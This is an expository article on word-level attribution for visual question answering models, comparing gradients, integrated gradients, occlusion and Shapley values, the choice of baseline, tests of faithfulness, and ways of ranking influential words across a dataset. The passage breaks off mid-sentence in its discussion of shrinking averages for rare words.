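# Word-level attribution in visual question answering and how far it explains the model

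## What does it mean to credit an answer to single words?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image or a video. Word-level attribution analyses a VQA system by giving each word of the question a number, its attribution score, for how much that word contributed to one answer about one image. Researchers use the scores mainly to look for systems that give right answers for the wrong reasons. Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2020 and concerns fairly small models that choose an answer from a list. The models of 2025 and 2026 write their answers out, which changes what attribution has to explain.

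### The task and the systems

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and released a large dataset for it. Online workers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs, such as "What color are her eyes?", and ten other workers answered each question. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it. About 89% of the workers' answers are a single word.

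Short, repetitive answers made it natural to treat the task as classification. In *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, Kazemi and Elqursh (2017) kept the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data, which cover 92% of the answers in the validation set, and trained a model to assign probabilities to them. The model could not give an answer outside that list. For one photograph and the question "What color is the ball?", it gave 0.33 to "red and white", 0.22 to "red", 0.19 to "white and red" and 0.17 to "white". The model treats "red and white" and "white and red" as different answers, so a word that shifted probability from one to the other would receive a score for it.

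The model first splits the question into tokens, which are whole words here but often pieces of words in newer systems. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (300 in this model) that represents the token in all later calculations. A recurrent network processes the embeddings in order and condenses them into a summary of the question. The summary determines which parts of the image get the most weight, and the final layers combine the summary and the image into one score per answer. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

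Since embeddings consist of numbers, one can calculate how fast an answer's probability would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The gradient is the collection of all these rates. It exists for embeddings but not for words, because a word such as "ball" can't be changed by a tiny amount to give another English word.

A vision-language model takes image and text tokens together and generates its answer as text. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) described the field as moving towards such models. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has these three parts. Its encoder turns the picture into features, a small network merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and the language model receives these tokens.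 The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. It generates only text tokens and uses the visual ones only as input (*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, 2026).

When a model generates its answer token by token, there is no single number to explain. It produces "red and white" in several steps, each with its own probabilities, so the word "ball" can have one score for its effect on "red" and another for its effect on "white". *DEX-AR* (2026) notes that the tokens already generated also influence each step, so some of the credit for "white" belongs to the preceding "red and". Asking a closed question and comparing only the permitted answers is one way to get a single number. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) does this by restricting the softmax to "yes" and "no", which turns the generator into a two-way classifier and discards the probability assigned to other words.

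### A model in which word credit is exact

One early system's answers can be credited to single words without a theory of attribution. *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2015) describes iBOWIMG, a model that treats the question as a bag of words, ignoring word order. Its vocabulary contains 5,746 words, and it can give 5,216 different answers. It scored 55.7% on the development test set of the 2015 benchmark, about 1.5 points behind the best system in the paper's comparison.

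The score of an answer before the softmax is

r = M_w x_w + M_v x_v

where x_w holds the question's word features, x_v holds the image features, and the two M's are tables of learned weights. Because x_w is itself a sum over the words in the question, the first term splits into one number per word. Each word's part can be read straight off the weights.

In this example, a model with only three possible answers receives a picture of two dogs and the question "how many dogs". All the weights in this table are invented.

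| Answer | how | many | dogs | image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| "3" | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| "brown" | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The answer is "2", and the word "many" supplies half of its score. If "many" is deleted, the score for "2" drops to 3.0 and the score for "brown" rises to 3.5, so "brown" becomes the answer. The table is enough to predict this without running the model again.

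"Many" adds exactly as much to the score of "3" as to that of "2", so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Of the one-point margin between the two answers, 0.9 comes from the image and 0.1 from "dogs". The credits add up to an answer's score, but the softmax that turns scores into probabilities is not additive. Deleting "how" lowers the probability of "2" only from 0.72 to 0.70, because the score of its nearest rival falls by the same amount. Deleting "many", which has three times the credit, lowers the probability to 0.33, a drop about twenty times as large.

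The real model shows the same pattern. For one picture and the question "what are they doing", iBOWIMG correctly answered "playing baseball" with a score of 10.67, of which 8.66 came from the words and 2.01 from the image. But the words alone gave "playing wii" 10.62, almost two points more than they gave the correct answer, and the image's small contribution reversed that ranking. The larger contribution from the words explains why the model answered "playing baseball" at all, but not why it chose that answer over "playing wii".

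### Where the sum breaks down

Some ordinary tasks are impossible for a model whose score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is a question part plus an image part. Suppose it must answer "is the ball red?" and "is the ball blue?" for a picture of a red ball and a picture of a blue one. To answer "yes" correctly in two cases, the sum of all four parts must be positive. The two cases where "no" is correct contain the same four parts but require that sum to be negative, so no choice of weights gets all four answers right.

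Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measured how much accuracy a trained model loses when it is replaced by an additive one, whose output is a text part plus an image part. They call models that can't be written this way interactive. To find the closest additive approximation, they run the model on every pairing of questions and images in a sample, including mismatched pairs, and average the results. They applied this method to LXMERT, a leading classifier of the period. On the second version of the VQA dataset, LXMERT's accuracy was 70.3% and the approximation's was 40.5%, compared with 23.4% for always giving the most common answer. So about thirty points depended on combinations of question and image. A sum over single words would also lose interactions among the words, which this approximation keeps. The effect of "not", for example, depends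 on the word it negates.

When inputs interact, a word's contribution to the score can't be defined by a single number without further assumptions. Suppose the score for "yes" is 1 when the question contains "red" and the ball in the picture is red, and 0 otherwise. Deleting the word lowers the score by 1, and so does painting the ball blue, so the two credits add up to 2 even though the score is only 1. If we instead add the word and the red ball one at a time, the score rises only when we add the second, which therefore gets all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives each half the credit. Holding the picture fixed gives the word all of it. The model doesn't determine which of these rules to use, so the attribution method has to specify one.

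*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) measures how much each word in a question contributes to the answer while keeping the image fixed. It uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative starting point, called the baseline, to the real question. The baseline here is an empty question with the same image, so any joint effect of a word and the image is credited to the word. This suits a study of the question, but a high score cannot show that the word affected the answer independently of the image.

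### Influence, response to change, and understanding

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the method to the Kazemi and Elqursh model. In one of their examples, the question is "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the model correctly answers "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", have high scores. People have drawn three kinds of conclusion from scores like these, and each kind needs different evidence.

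One concerns influence: relative to an empty question, these words moved the probability of "very". That is what the method computes.

A word's score cannot show how the model would answer if another word replaced it, because the score contains no information about the new word. The researchers therefore had to test the changed questions. When they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the model still answered "very", and it gave the same answer when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. The low score for "symmetrical" correctly suggested this outcome but could not have guaranteed it. Even in the exact table above, the score of 3.0 for "many" does not help predict the answer to "how old dogs".

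Judging whether a model understands a question also requires a standard for which words should matter. Mudrakarta and colleagues use human judgment as that standard, on the premise that most people are good enough at answering questions to know which words are important. This seems fair for "symmetrical" and "spherical", since a competent reader would answer the two questions differently. The question about speaking bricks is weaker evidence because it has no right answer, yet the classifier must return something from its list, and "very" is no worse than most of the other options.

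High scores on sensible words do not show that a model understands the question. In iBOWIMG, the informative word is "doing" for the answer "texting" and "eating" for the answer "hot dog", roughly the words a person would pick. Yet Zhou and colleagues describe their model as essentially memorising correlations between informative words, visual features and answers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

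Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A colour map of the brick question that highlighted "symmetrical" would be the more plausible explanation, but the substitutions indicate that it would be misleading.

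Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though they had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want no human judgement in tests of faithfulness. They also note that scoring words one by one assumes that the words contribute independently, which is already in doubt from the example of the red and blue balls. Since any such explanation is an approximation, they argue for asking how faithful it is, for which models and which inputs, instead of expecting a yes or no.

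The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating them an open problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one of the stricter definitions. Scores are faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions if they predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. The second condition is hard to meet in VQA when the intervention removes the whole question, because people wrote the training questions and left none of them empty. If removing the question lowers the probability of an answer, part of the drop may come from the missing words and part from the unfamiliar input.

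The tests can also contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common ones. Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model's support for its prediction remains. Comprehensiveness deletes the highlighted words and checks whether that support drops sharply. Infidelity measures how well the summed scores predict the effects of many perturbations. Any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when two words carry the same information, because either word alone is enough to support the prediction and deleting only one has little effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general notion of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that whoever runs a test has to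 justify those choices for the intended use. A claim that a method is faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the method passed.

### One example and a whole dataset

An attribution score applies to one word in one question about one image, but people usually want to make broader claims, such as that a model ignores nouns.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, tested how well word scores from a single example support general claims about a model, using one that classifies the sentiment of written sentences. In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02, which suggests that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and disregards grammatical filler. They turned both ideas into rules and checked them against the data. Of the words more positive than "memorable", only 3.1% scored at least 0.48. To make the rule right about 90%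 of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which made the rule almost uninformative. The rule that filler words score between −0.05 and 0.05 held for 64% of them, so more than a third had more influence than the single example suggested.

These figures come from text without images, and a VQA model might be more or less regular, but the gap in the reasoning is the same. Mudrakarta and colleagues report that the highly attributed words across their examples are mostly ones like "there", "what", "how" and "doing". This is a claim about a dataset, so it needs a rule for combining thousands of separate scores. The rule could add up a word's scores, average them over its occurrences, or count the questions in which the word ranks first. A word that appears in a third of the questions can rank at the top under one rule and far down under another.

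## How is a score for each word computed?

Attribution methods compute a separate set of word scores for each question, which can then be added, averaged or counted over a dataset. They all treat the model as a function F that maps a question to one number while the image stays the same. Mudrakarta and colleagues use the probability of the model's answer as F, while other researchers use that answer's score before the softmax. The methods differ in how they change the question and how they convert the resulting changes in F into word scores.

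A small example brings out the differences. Suppose a question contains the words "color" and "shade", and either one alone is enough for the model to answer "red". Let x₁ and x₂ stand for how much of each word is present, from 0 for an absent word to 1 for the real one, and let

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

F is 0 with neither word and 1 with one or both. The actual question, which has both words, is the point (1, 1), and the baseline, the empty question, is (0, 0).

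### Gradients at the real question

The plain gradient takes the slopes of F at the real question as the scores. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents it as a first-order approximation:

F(x + Δx) ≈ F(x) + (∂F/∂x) Δx

If the slope ∂F/∂x is close to zero, small changes in that input hardly affect the output. In the example, the two inputs add up to 2, well above the cap of 1, so F is flat and the gradient is (0, 0). This correctly reflects that fading either word slightly leaves the answer unchanged, but it does not measure the effect of removing a word entirely.

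Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's (2017) main objection to gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is that they can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. Their example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and must account for the whole rise.

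The softmax causes a milder form of the problem. In the dog-counting example from the previous section, deleting "many" lowers the probability of "2" by 0.39. But the slope of that probability with respect to the presence of "many" is only about 0.06, because small changes around the real question raise or lower "2" and its closest rival together. Using the slope to predict the effect of the deletion would underestimate it by a factor of about six.

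Gradient times input multiplies each input's slope by its value. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value, which is exactly what the input adds to the output, so Sundararajan and colleagues call the product a reasonable starting point. Applied to the answer scores of the bag-of-words model iBOWIMG, the method gives the same exact word credits that can be read directly from the weights. It doesn't help where the output is flat. In the either-word example, both slopes are zero, so multiplying them by 1 leaves (0, 0).

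Guided backpropagation changes the way a computer calculates the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation starts at the output and passes a signal back through the layers. At each ReLU the signal continues if the ReLU's input was positive and stops otherwise. Guided backpropagation also stops every negative signal. If h is the input to the ReLU and G_out is the signal arriving from the output side, the signal that continues is

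G_in = [h > 0] · [G_out > 0] · G_out

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The rule comes from work on image classifiers, where it produces sharper pictures. What comes out is no longer the gradient of F.

One consequence is that the scores can depend on how a network happens to be built. Two networks that both compute the either-word function for inputs between 0 and 1 are

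1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)  and  ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At the input (1, 1), the ReLU in the first network is off, so guided backpropagation gives (0, 0). In the second network both ReLUs are on. Guided backpropagation passes the positive signal through one and blocks the negative signal at the other, so the scores are (1, 1). The ordinary gradient is zero in both networks, in the second because the two signals cancel.

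Sundararajan and colleagues criticize guided backpropagation for a related reason. They construct a network in which raising one input steadily lowers the output, yet that input always gets a score of zero because the method blocks the negative signal passed back towards it. Similarly, a word in a question that counts against the chosen answer could be missing from the explanation.

### Integrated gradients

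Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets around flat regions by measuring the slopes all along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. The integral is the average slope for input i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the total change in input i from the start of the line to the end.

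In the either-word example, the line runs through the points (α, α). While α is below one half, x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and both slopes are 1. Once α passes one half, F is at its cap and both slopes are 0. The average slope is 1/2 and each input changes by 1, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). F rises only while both words are fading in at the same rate, and each word gets half of the rise.

The method relies on the model's behaviour at points along the line, which don't correspond to questions anyone could type. For example, the list of numbers halfway between padding and "color" doesn't represent any word.

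In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

With one step, the sum uses only the gradient at the real input, so with a zero baseline the result is gradient times input. With five steps, the slopes in the example are 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, each word gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96.

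The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the total of the approximate scores can be checked against this difference without knowing the exact scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation system. Even when the total is correct, individual scores may be wrong, because errors for different words can cancel.

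### Choosing the baseline

IG explains the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the scores measure. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that carries no signal and at which F is close to zero. For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings. Such an embedding isn't a valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit of unimportance.

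Mudrakarta and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, the filler that marks empty positions, as their empty question. The image stays in place, so a model can still guess the answer from it, and F is often well above zero at this baseline. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.3 without the question and 0.8 with it, the word scores add up to only 0.5.

They also leave out every question for which the model's top answer stays the same when the question is empty, because they consider the scores uninformative there. This seems stricter than necessary. The top answer can stay the same while its probability rises from 0.3 with the empty question to 0.8 with the full one, and that increase could still be divided among the words. Because of the omission, any statistics built on the scores describe only questions whose wording changed the top answer.

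Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that an input equal to its baseline value always scores zero, because of the factor (x_i − x′_i). With a black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird score zero. Similarly, if the baseline for a question consisted of "unknown word" tokens, any word outside the model's vocabulary would score zero, however much its presence affected the answer.

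Researchers can test how much the choice of baseline matters by using a model whose important words are known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in the training texts for classifiers, so that a planted word determined the correct label. They confirmed that the trained models relied on these words, then checked which methods ranked them first. For BERT, a widely used language model, on short film reviews, IG ranked the planted word first in 29% of cases with a zero baseline, 71% with a mask token and 79% with padding. On longer reviews, the figures were 59%, 99% and 28%. Padding was therefore the best of the three baselines on short reviews and the worst on longer ones, even though the method and type of model were the same.

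### The properties claimed for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG mainly by axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. One axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness ["grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign"]() of the scores.

 

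When F is a probability, a score of 0.2 therefore stands for 20 percentage points of the change from the baseline.

A word without influence should get a score of zero, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* calls "dummy". The formal property covers only inputs that make no difference whatever the other inputs are. Mudrakarta and colleagues informally describe a word without influence as one that can be varied, with all else fixed, without changing the output. If "all else" means the rest of the actual question, the either-word example contradicts the claim that such a word gets zero. With "shade" present, fading "color" in or out never changes F, yet IG gives "color" a score of 1/2.

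If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Mudrakarta and colleagues claim more generally that influential variables always get some attribution, but an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that this is too strong. Take F = min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so it gets the full credit of 1 and x₂ gets nothing, although lowering x₂ to 0.5 would halve the output.

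Linearity means that if F is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Subtracting a word's score for "3" from its score for "2" therefore gives its contribution to the margin between the two answers. Symmetry means that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes F and they have equal values both in the question and in the baseline. "Color" and "shade" meet this condition in the example. Words in a real question hardly ever do, since they have different embeddings and positions.

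Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only methods of this family, which add up gradients along a path, can have the required properties. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where extra demand never lowers the cost. A network's output, however, can fall when an input increases, and a method whose path doubles back on itself then satisfies the axioms without belonging to the family. They restored the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. IG still has the required properties, but the argument that they uniquely identify it is weaker than the original paper suggested.

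### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes one word, runs the model again and records the change:

O_i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Scoring the words of an n-word question by removing them one at a time takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full question and one for each removed word. The method works on any model whose output probabilities are available. A word can be deleted, which shortens the question and puts the words on either side next to each other, or replaced with a mask token, which keeps the other words in position but adds a symbol that may have been rare in the model's training data.

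In the either-word example, occlusion gives (0, 0) because when one word is removed entirely, the other is enough. The plain gradient also gives (0, 0), but because fading the words slightly has no effect. Removing both words would take F from 1 to 0, which no test that removes one word at a time can reveal.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with such cases by measuring a word's effect in the company of every possible subset of the other words. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are present and the rest are at their baseline values. For a question with the set of words N, n of them in all, the score of word i is

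φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. The second is the effect of adding word i to the words in S. The score is therefore the average effect of adding word i over all orders.

The two words in the example can be added in two orders. If "color" comes first, it raises F from 0 to 1 and "shade" adds nothing. In the other order, "shade" gets the full credit of 1. The averages are (1/2, 1/2), the same as with IG, but the two methods don't always agree. For min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3), IG gives (1, 0), while Shapley values are again (1/2, 1/2) because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective".

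The number of subsets doubles with every word, which makes exact calculation difficult. The twelve-word question about the white bricks has 4,096 subsets and needs a run for each, compared with 13 runs for occlusion. That is feasible for one question but takes a lot of computation for a whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features, where it takes more than a million evaluations.

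Researchers therefore sample orders at random and average the results. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the example, every sampled order gives one word 1 and the other 0, so the two average scores always add up to 1. After 100 orders, a word's score is typically within about 0.05 of the true value of 0.5.

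Sampling still requires a choice about how to represent an absent word. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common approaches. One replaces the missing words with baseline values, which produces fragments such as "how the white either". The other averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the words still present. This avoids unnatural fragments but requires estimating which questions are likely given a few of their words. The two approaches give different scores when features depend on one another, as words in a question do.

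Sarpong and Commey use F = x₁x₂ to represent a model that needs both words instead of either one. Its output is again 0 for the empty question and 1 for the full question.

| Method | Either word suffices | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without multiplying by the input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

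Occlusion gives the two models different scores, but they add up to 0 for the first model and 2 for the second, when the change to explain is 1 in both. IG and Shapley values add up to 1, but they are identical for the two models. Removing a word that scores 1/2 would change nothing in the first model and reduce the output to zero in the second, so the score doesn't mean that removing the word would halve the output. Running occlusion alongside IG can help, since a word with a high IG score and no effect when removed probably has a substitute elsewhere in the question.

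### From embeddings to words

So far each word has been a single number. In a real model IG returns one contribution for every dimension of the embedding, 300 per word in the Kazemi and Elqursh classifier, and a further rule has to merge them. The rule can decide which word comes out on top. Suppose two words have embeddings of two dimensions, with these contributions:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
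|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Word B | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Word A scores five times as high as word B under the signed sum, but B scores more than twice as high as A when absolute values are summed instead. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, also ranks B higher, at 1.20 against 0.61 for A.

The signed sum is mathematically preferable for IG because it preserves completeness, so the word scores still add up to the change in output, and because it doesn't depend on the coordinates. As *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) notes, embedding dimensions are not interpretable, and a network could store its words in rotated coordinates and compute the same answers. If one axis pointed straight from the baseline to word B, word B's contributions would be 0.1 and 0. The signed sum would still be 0.1, but the sum of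 absolute values would fall from 1.7 to 0.1.

Some experiments nevertheless favour norms. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested multilingual models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that a faithful method should give matching scores to matching words in a sentence and its translation. For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.06 with the mean over the dimensions, which ranks words just as the signed sum does, and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For IG, it was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. However, because the test measures consistency, a score that simply favoured long or rare words in every language could also do well on it.

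Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words give firmer evidence, because the right answer is known. With the plain gradient on BERT and short reviews, the L2 norm ranked the planted word first in 99% of cases and the mean in about 41%. The mean's poor result is unsurprising, because averaging the plain gradient measures the effect of raising every dimension by the same amount, and no word corresponds to a move in that direction. Gradient times input does have a meaningful sum, but it found the planted word in only 29% of cases on BERT, compared with every case on an older recurrent network. So the mathematical argument for signed sums doesn't guarantee that they will identify the right word.

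Newer models often split a word into several tokens, so scoring a word takes another step. For IG, the natural choice is to add up the tokens' scores, which again preserves the total. Occlusion has to remove all the tokens at once. If either half of a split word is enough for the model to recognise it, removing the halves separately gives each a score of zero, as in the either-word example, even when the model needs the word to reach its answer.

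Splitting a word into tokens can also change its share of the credit. Suppose the model needs every token of two words to produce an answer, and one of those words is split into two tokens. Shapley values computed for tokens give each token 1/3 of the credit, so the split word gets 2/3, whereas Shapley values computed for whole words give each word 1/2. Both versions satisfy the same axioms, so anyone comparing word scores has to state whether they were computed for tokens or for whole words.

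### A calculation in practice, and the scaling of scores

Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, has a tutorial that carries out these steps on an open-source VQA classifier. One of its questions is "what color is the elephant", with the answer "gray". The program applies IG to the word embeddings. The baseline is five padding tokens, one for each word, and the program gives the model a question length of five for it too. The program then takes 30 steps from the baseline to the question, adds up the contributions within each word, and prints the totals for the text and the image.

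The tutorial differs from the method of Mudrakarta and colleagues in two ways. It explains the answer's score before the softmax instead of its probability, although a companion tutorial for Captum's visual interface uses the probability. It also sets the image to zero in the baseline, so a word and the image share the credit for any joint effect instead of the word getting all of it. Word scores from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and question.

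For display, the tutorial divides the word scores by their L2 norm. Mudrakarta and colleagues instead divide by the largest absolute score in the question, so that the strongest word gets full colour. This makes words within a question easy to compare but hides the size of their effect. Suppose the words of one question score 0.60, 0.15 and −0.06, and those of another score 0.04, 0.01 and −0.004. The words raised the answer's probability by 0.69 in the first question but by less than 0.05 in the second, where the image and the model's default tendencies had already determined the answer. After scaling, both sets of scores become 1, 0.25 and −0.1, so a reader of the coloured text can't tell the two cases apart. The scaled scores also no longer add up to the change in output, so the raw scores are needed for adding across questions.

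### An early application to question words

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, applied guided backpropagation and occlusion to a VQA classifier that combined an image network with a recurrent network for the question. The part that processed the question contained no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gave ordinary gradients there. They ranked words by the size of the gradient. For occlusion, they deleted one word at a time, kept the image the same and measured the change in the probability of the original answer.

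Some of the results look sensible. When the model answered "no" to "Is this a whole orange?", the most important word was "whole". For the answer "broccoli", it was "vegetable". Goyal and colleagues also took the 15 most frequent parts of speech in the validation data, merged similar ones, and calculated how often a word of each type was the most important in its question. They divided by how often each type occurs so that common types would not rank high merely by being common. Question words such as "what" and "how" came first, followed by adjectives and nouns. The paper doesn't state which of the two methods produced this ranking.

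Goyal and colleagues expected question words and nouns to matter most to a "sensible" model, and took the result as a sign that the model had learned to focus on appropriate words. Two years later, Mudrakarta and colleagues counted the high scores of "what" and "how" in a different model as a weakness, because they regard such words as usually less important. The two groups differ less in their measurements than in their views of which words should matter. Both views have some merit, because "how many" shows that the answer should be a number, which is essential, but doesn't show what to count.

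Goyal and colleagues also used occlusion to predict whether the model's original answer was right. Deleting a word often changed the answer, and predictions based on the number of such changes were correct 72% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without the success rate of a simple guess for comparison. The prediction uses only how easily the answer changes, so it could work even if the ranking of the words were wrong.

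## Which words look influential, and how does dividing by frequency change the list?

Suppose a word occurs n times in a dataset, with scores a₁ to aₙ, and has the highest score in its question k times. There are then four simple ways to summarise its scores.

| Summary | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total attribution | a₁ + … + aₙ | How much did the word contribute over the whole dataset? |
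| Frequency-normalised attribution | (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n | How much does it contribute, on average, when it occurs? |
| Top-attribution count | k | In how many questions does it contribute the most? |
| Top-attribution rate | k / n | When it occurs, how often does it contribute the most? |

Because IG satisfies completeness, the totals of all words add up to the change in probability from the empty question, summed over the dataset. A word's total is its part of that sum, so it depends heavily on which questions the dataset contains. Removing a random half of the questions with "what" would reduce that word's total by about half but hardly change its mean.

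The two summaries based on k ignore the size of the scores. A word that raises the answer's probability by 0.60 and one that raises it by 0.04 each count once if each has the highest score in its question. The rate also depends on question length. If every word were equally likely to rank first, each would do so in 20% of five-word questions but only 8% of twelve-word ones. Repetition also lowers the rate. In "is the dog to the left of the cat", "the" occurs three times, but only one occurrence can have the highest score.

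### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented.

| Word | Occurrences | Mean score | Total | Top count | Top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what" | 4,000 | 0.20 | 800 | 600 | 15% |
| "color" | 1,000 | 0.50 | 500 | 700 | 70% |
| "spherical" | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 2 | 100% |

Ranking by total puts "what" first, "color" second and "spherical" third, and ranking by mean reverses that order. Ranking by top count puts "color" first and "what" second. All three rankings correctly describe the same scores. The total is the right measure for finding which words account for most of the model's behaviour on this dataset, and the mean is the right one for estimating how much a word will matter in a new question.

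A list of single words is a poor guide to whole classes of words, whichever summary it uses. Suppose the dataset also contains 500 nouns that are each the most influential word in three questions. Together they lead in 1,500 questions, more than "what" and "color" combined, but each noun ranks far below both words by top count. A reader of the list could conclude that nouns have little influence on the model. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2016 analysis by pooling words of the same part of speech before dividing by frequency.

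People who look for giveaway words in a dataset, without any model, face the same choice. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and an answer occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, a) = log₂ [ p(w, a) / (p(w) p(a)) ]

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by p(w, a), the proportion of questions that have both the word and the answer. Suppose "red" is the answer to 500 of 10,000 questions. "Color" occurs in 1,000 questions, and 200 of them have the answer "red", four times as many as expected by chance. "Lobster" occurs in only two questions, but the answer to both is "red", which is 20 times the number expected. PMI ranks "lobster" (4.3) above "color" (2.0), while LMI ranks "color" (0.04) above "lobster" (0.0009). PMI therefore behaves like the mean score, and LMI behaves like the total.

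### Averages of rare words

The mean of 0.80 for "spherical" describes the word's scores in two questions exactly, apart from any error in the attribution method, but it is an uncertain prediction of the score in a third. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the standard error of its mean is 0.3/√n, where n is the number of questions containing the word. That is about 0.005 for "what", 0.01 for "color" and 0.21 for "spherical".

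The problem gets worse when a dataset has many rare words, because more of them can reach the top of the ranking by chance. Suppose 1,000 words occur twice each, and each would average only 0.10 over many questions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 30 of these words will average above 0.50 by luck and outrank "color". If each word occurs five times, only one or two will.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum count. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) ranks words for text classifiers, and one version of its average leaves out any word with fewer than five occurrences. This removes the worst of the noise, but it treats a word with five occurrences as fully reliable while ignoring one with four.

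Shrinkage is more gradual. It pulls every mean towards a typical value, and pulls harder when the word is rare. One way to do this is to pretend that each word has m extra occurrences with a typical score, here 0.10:

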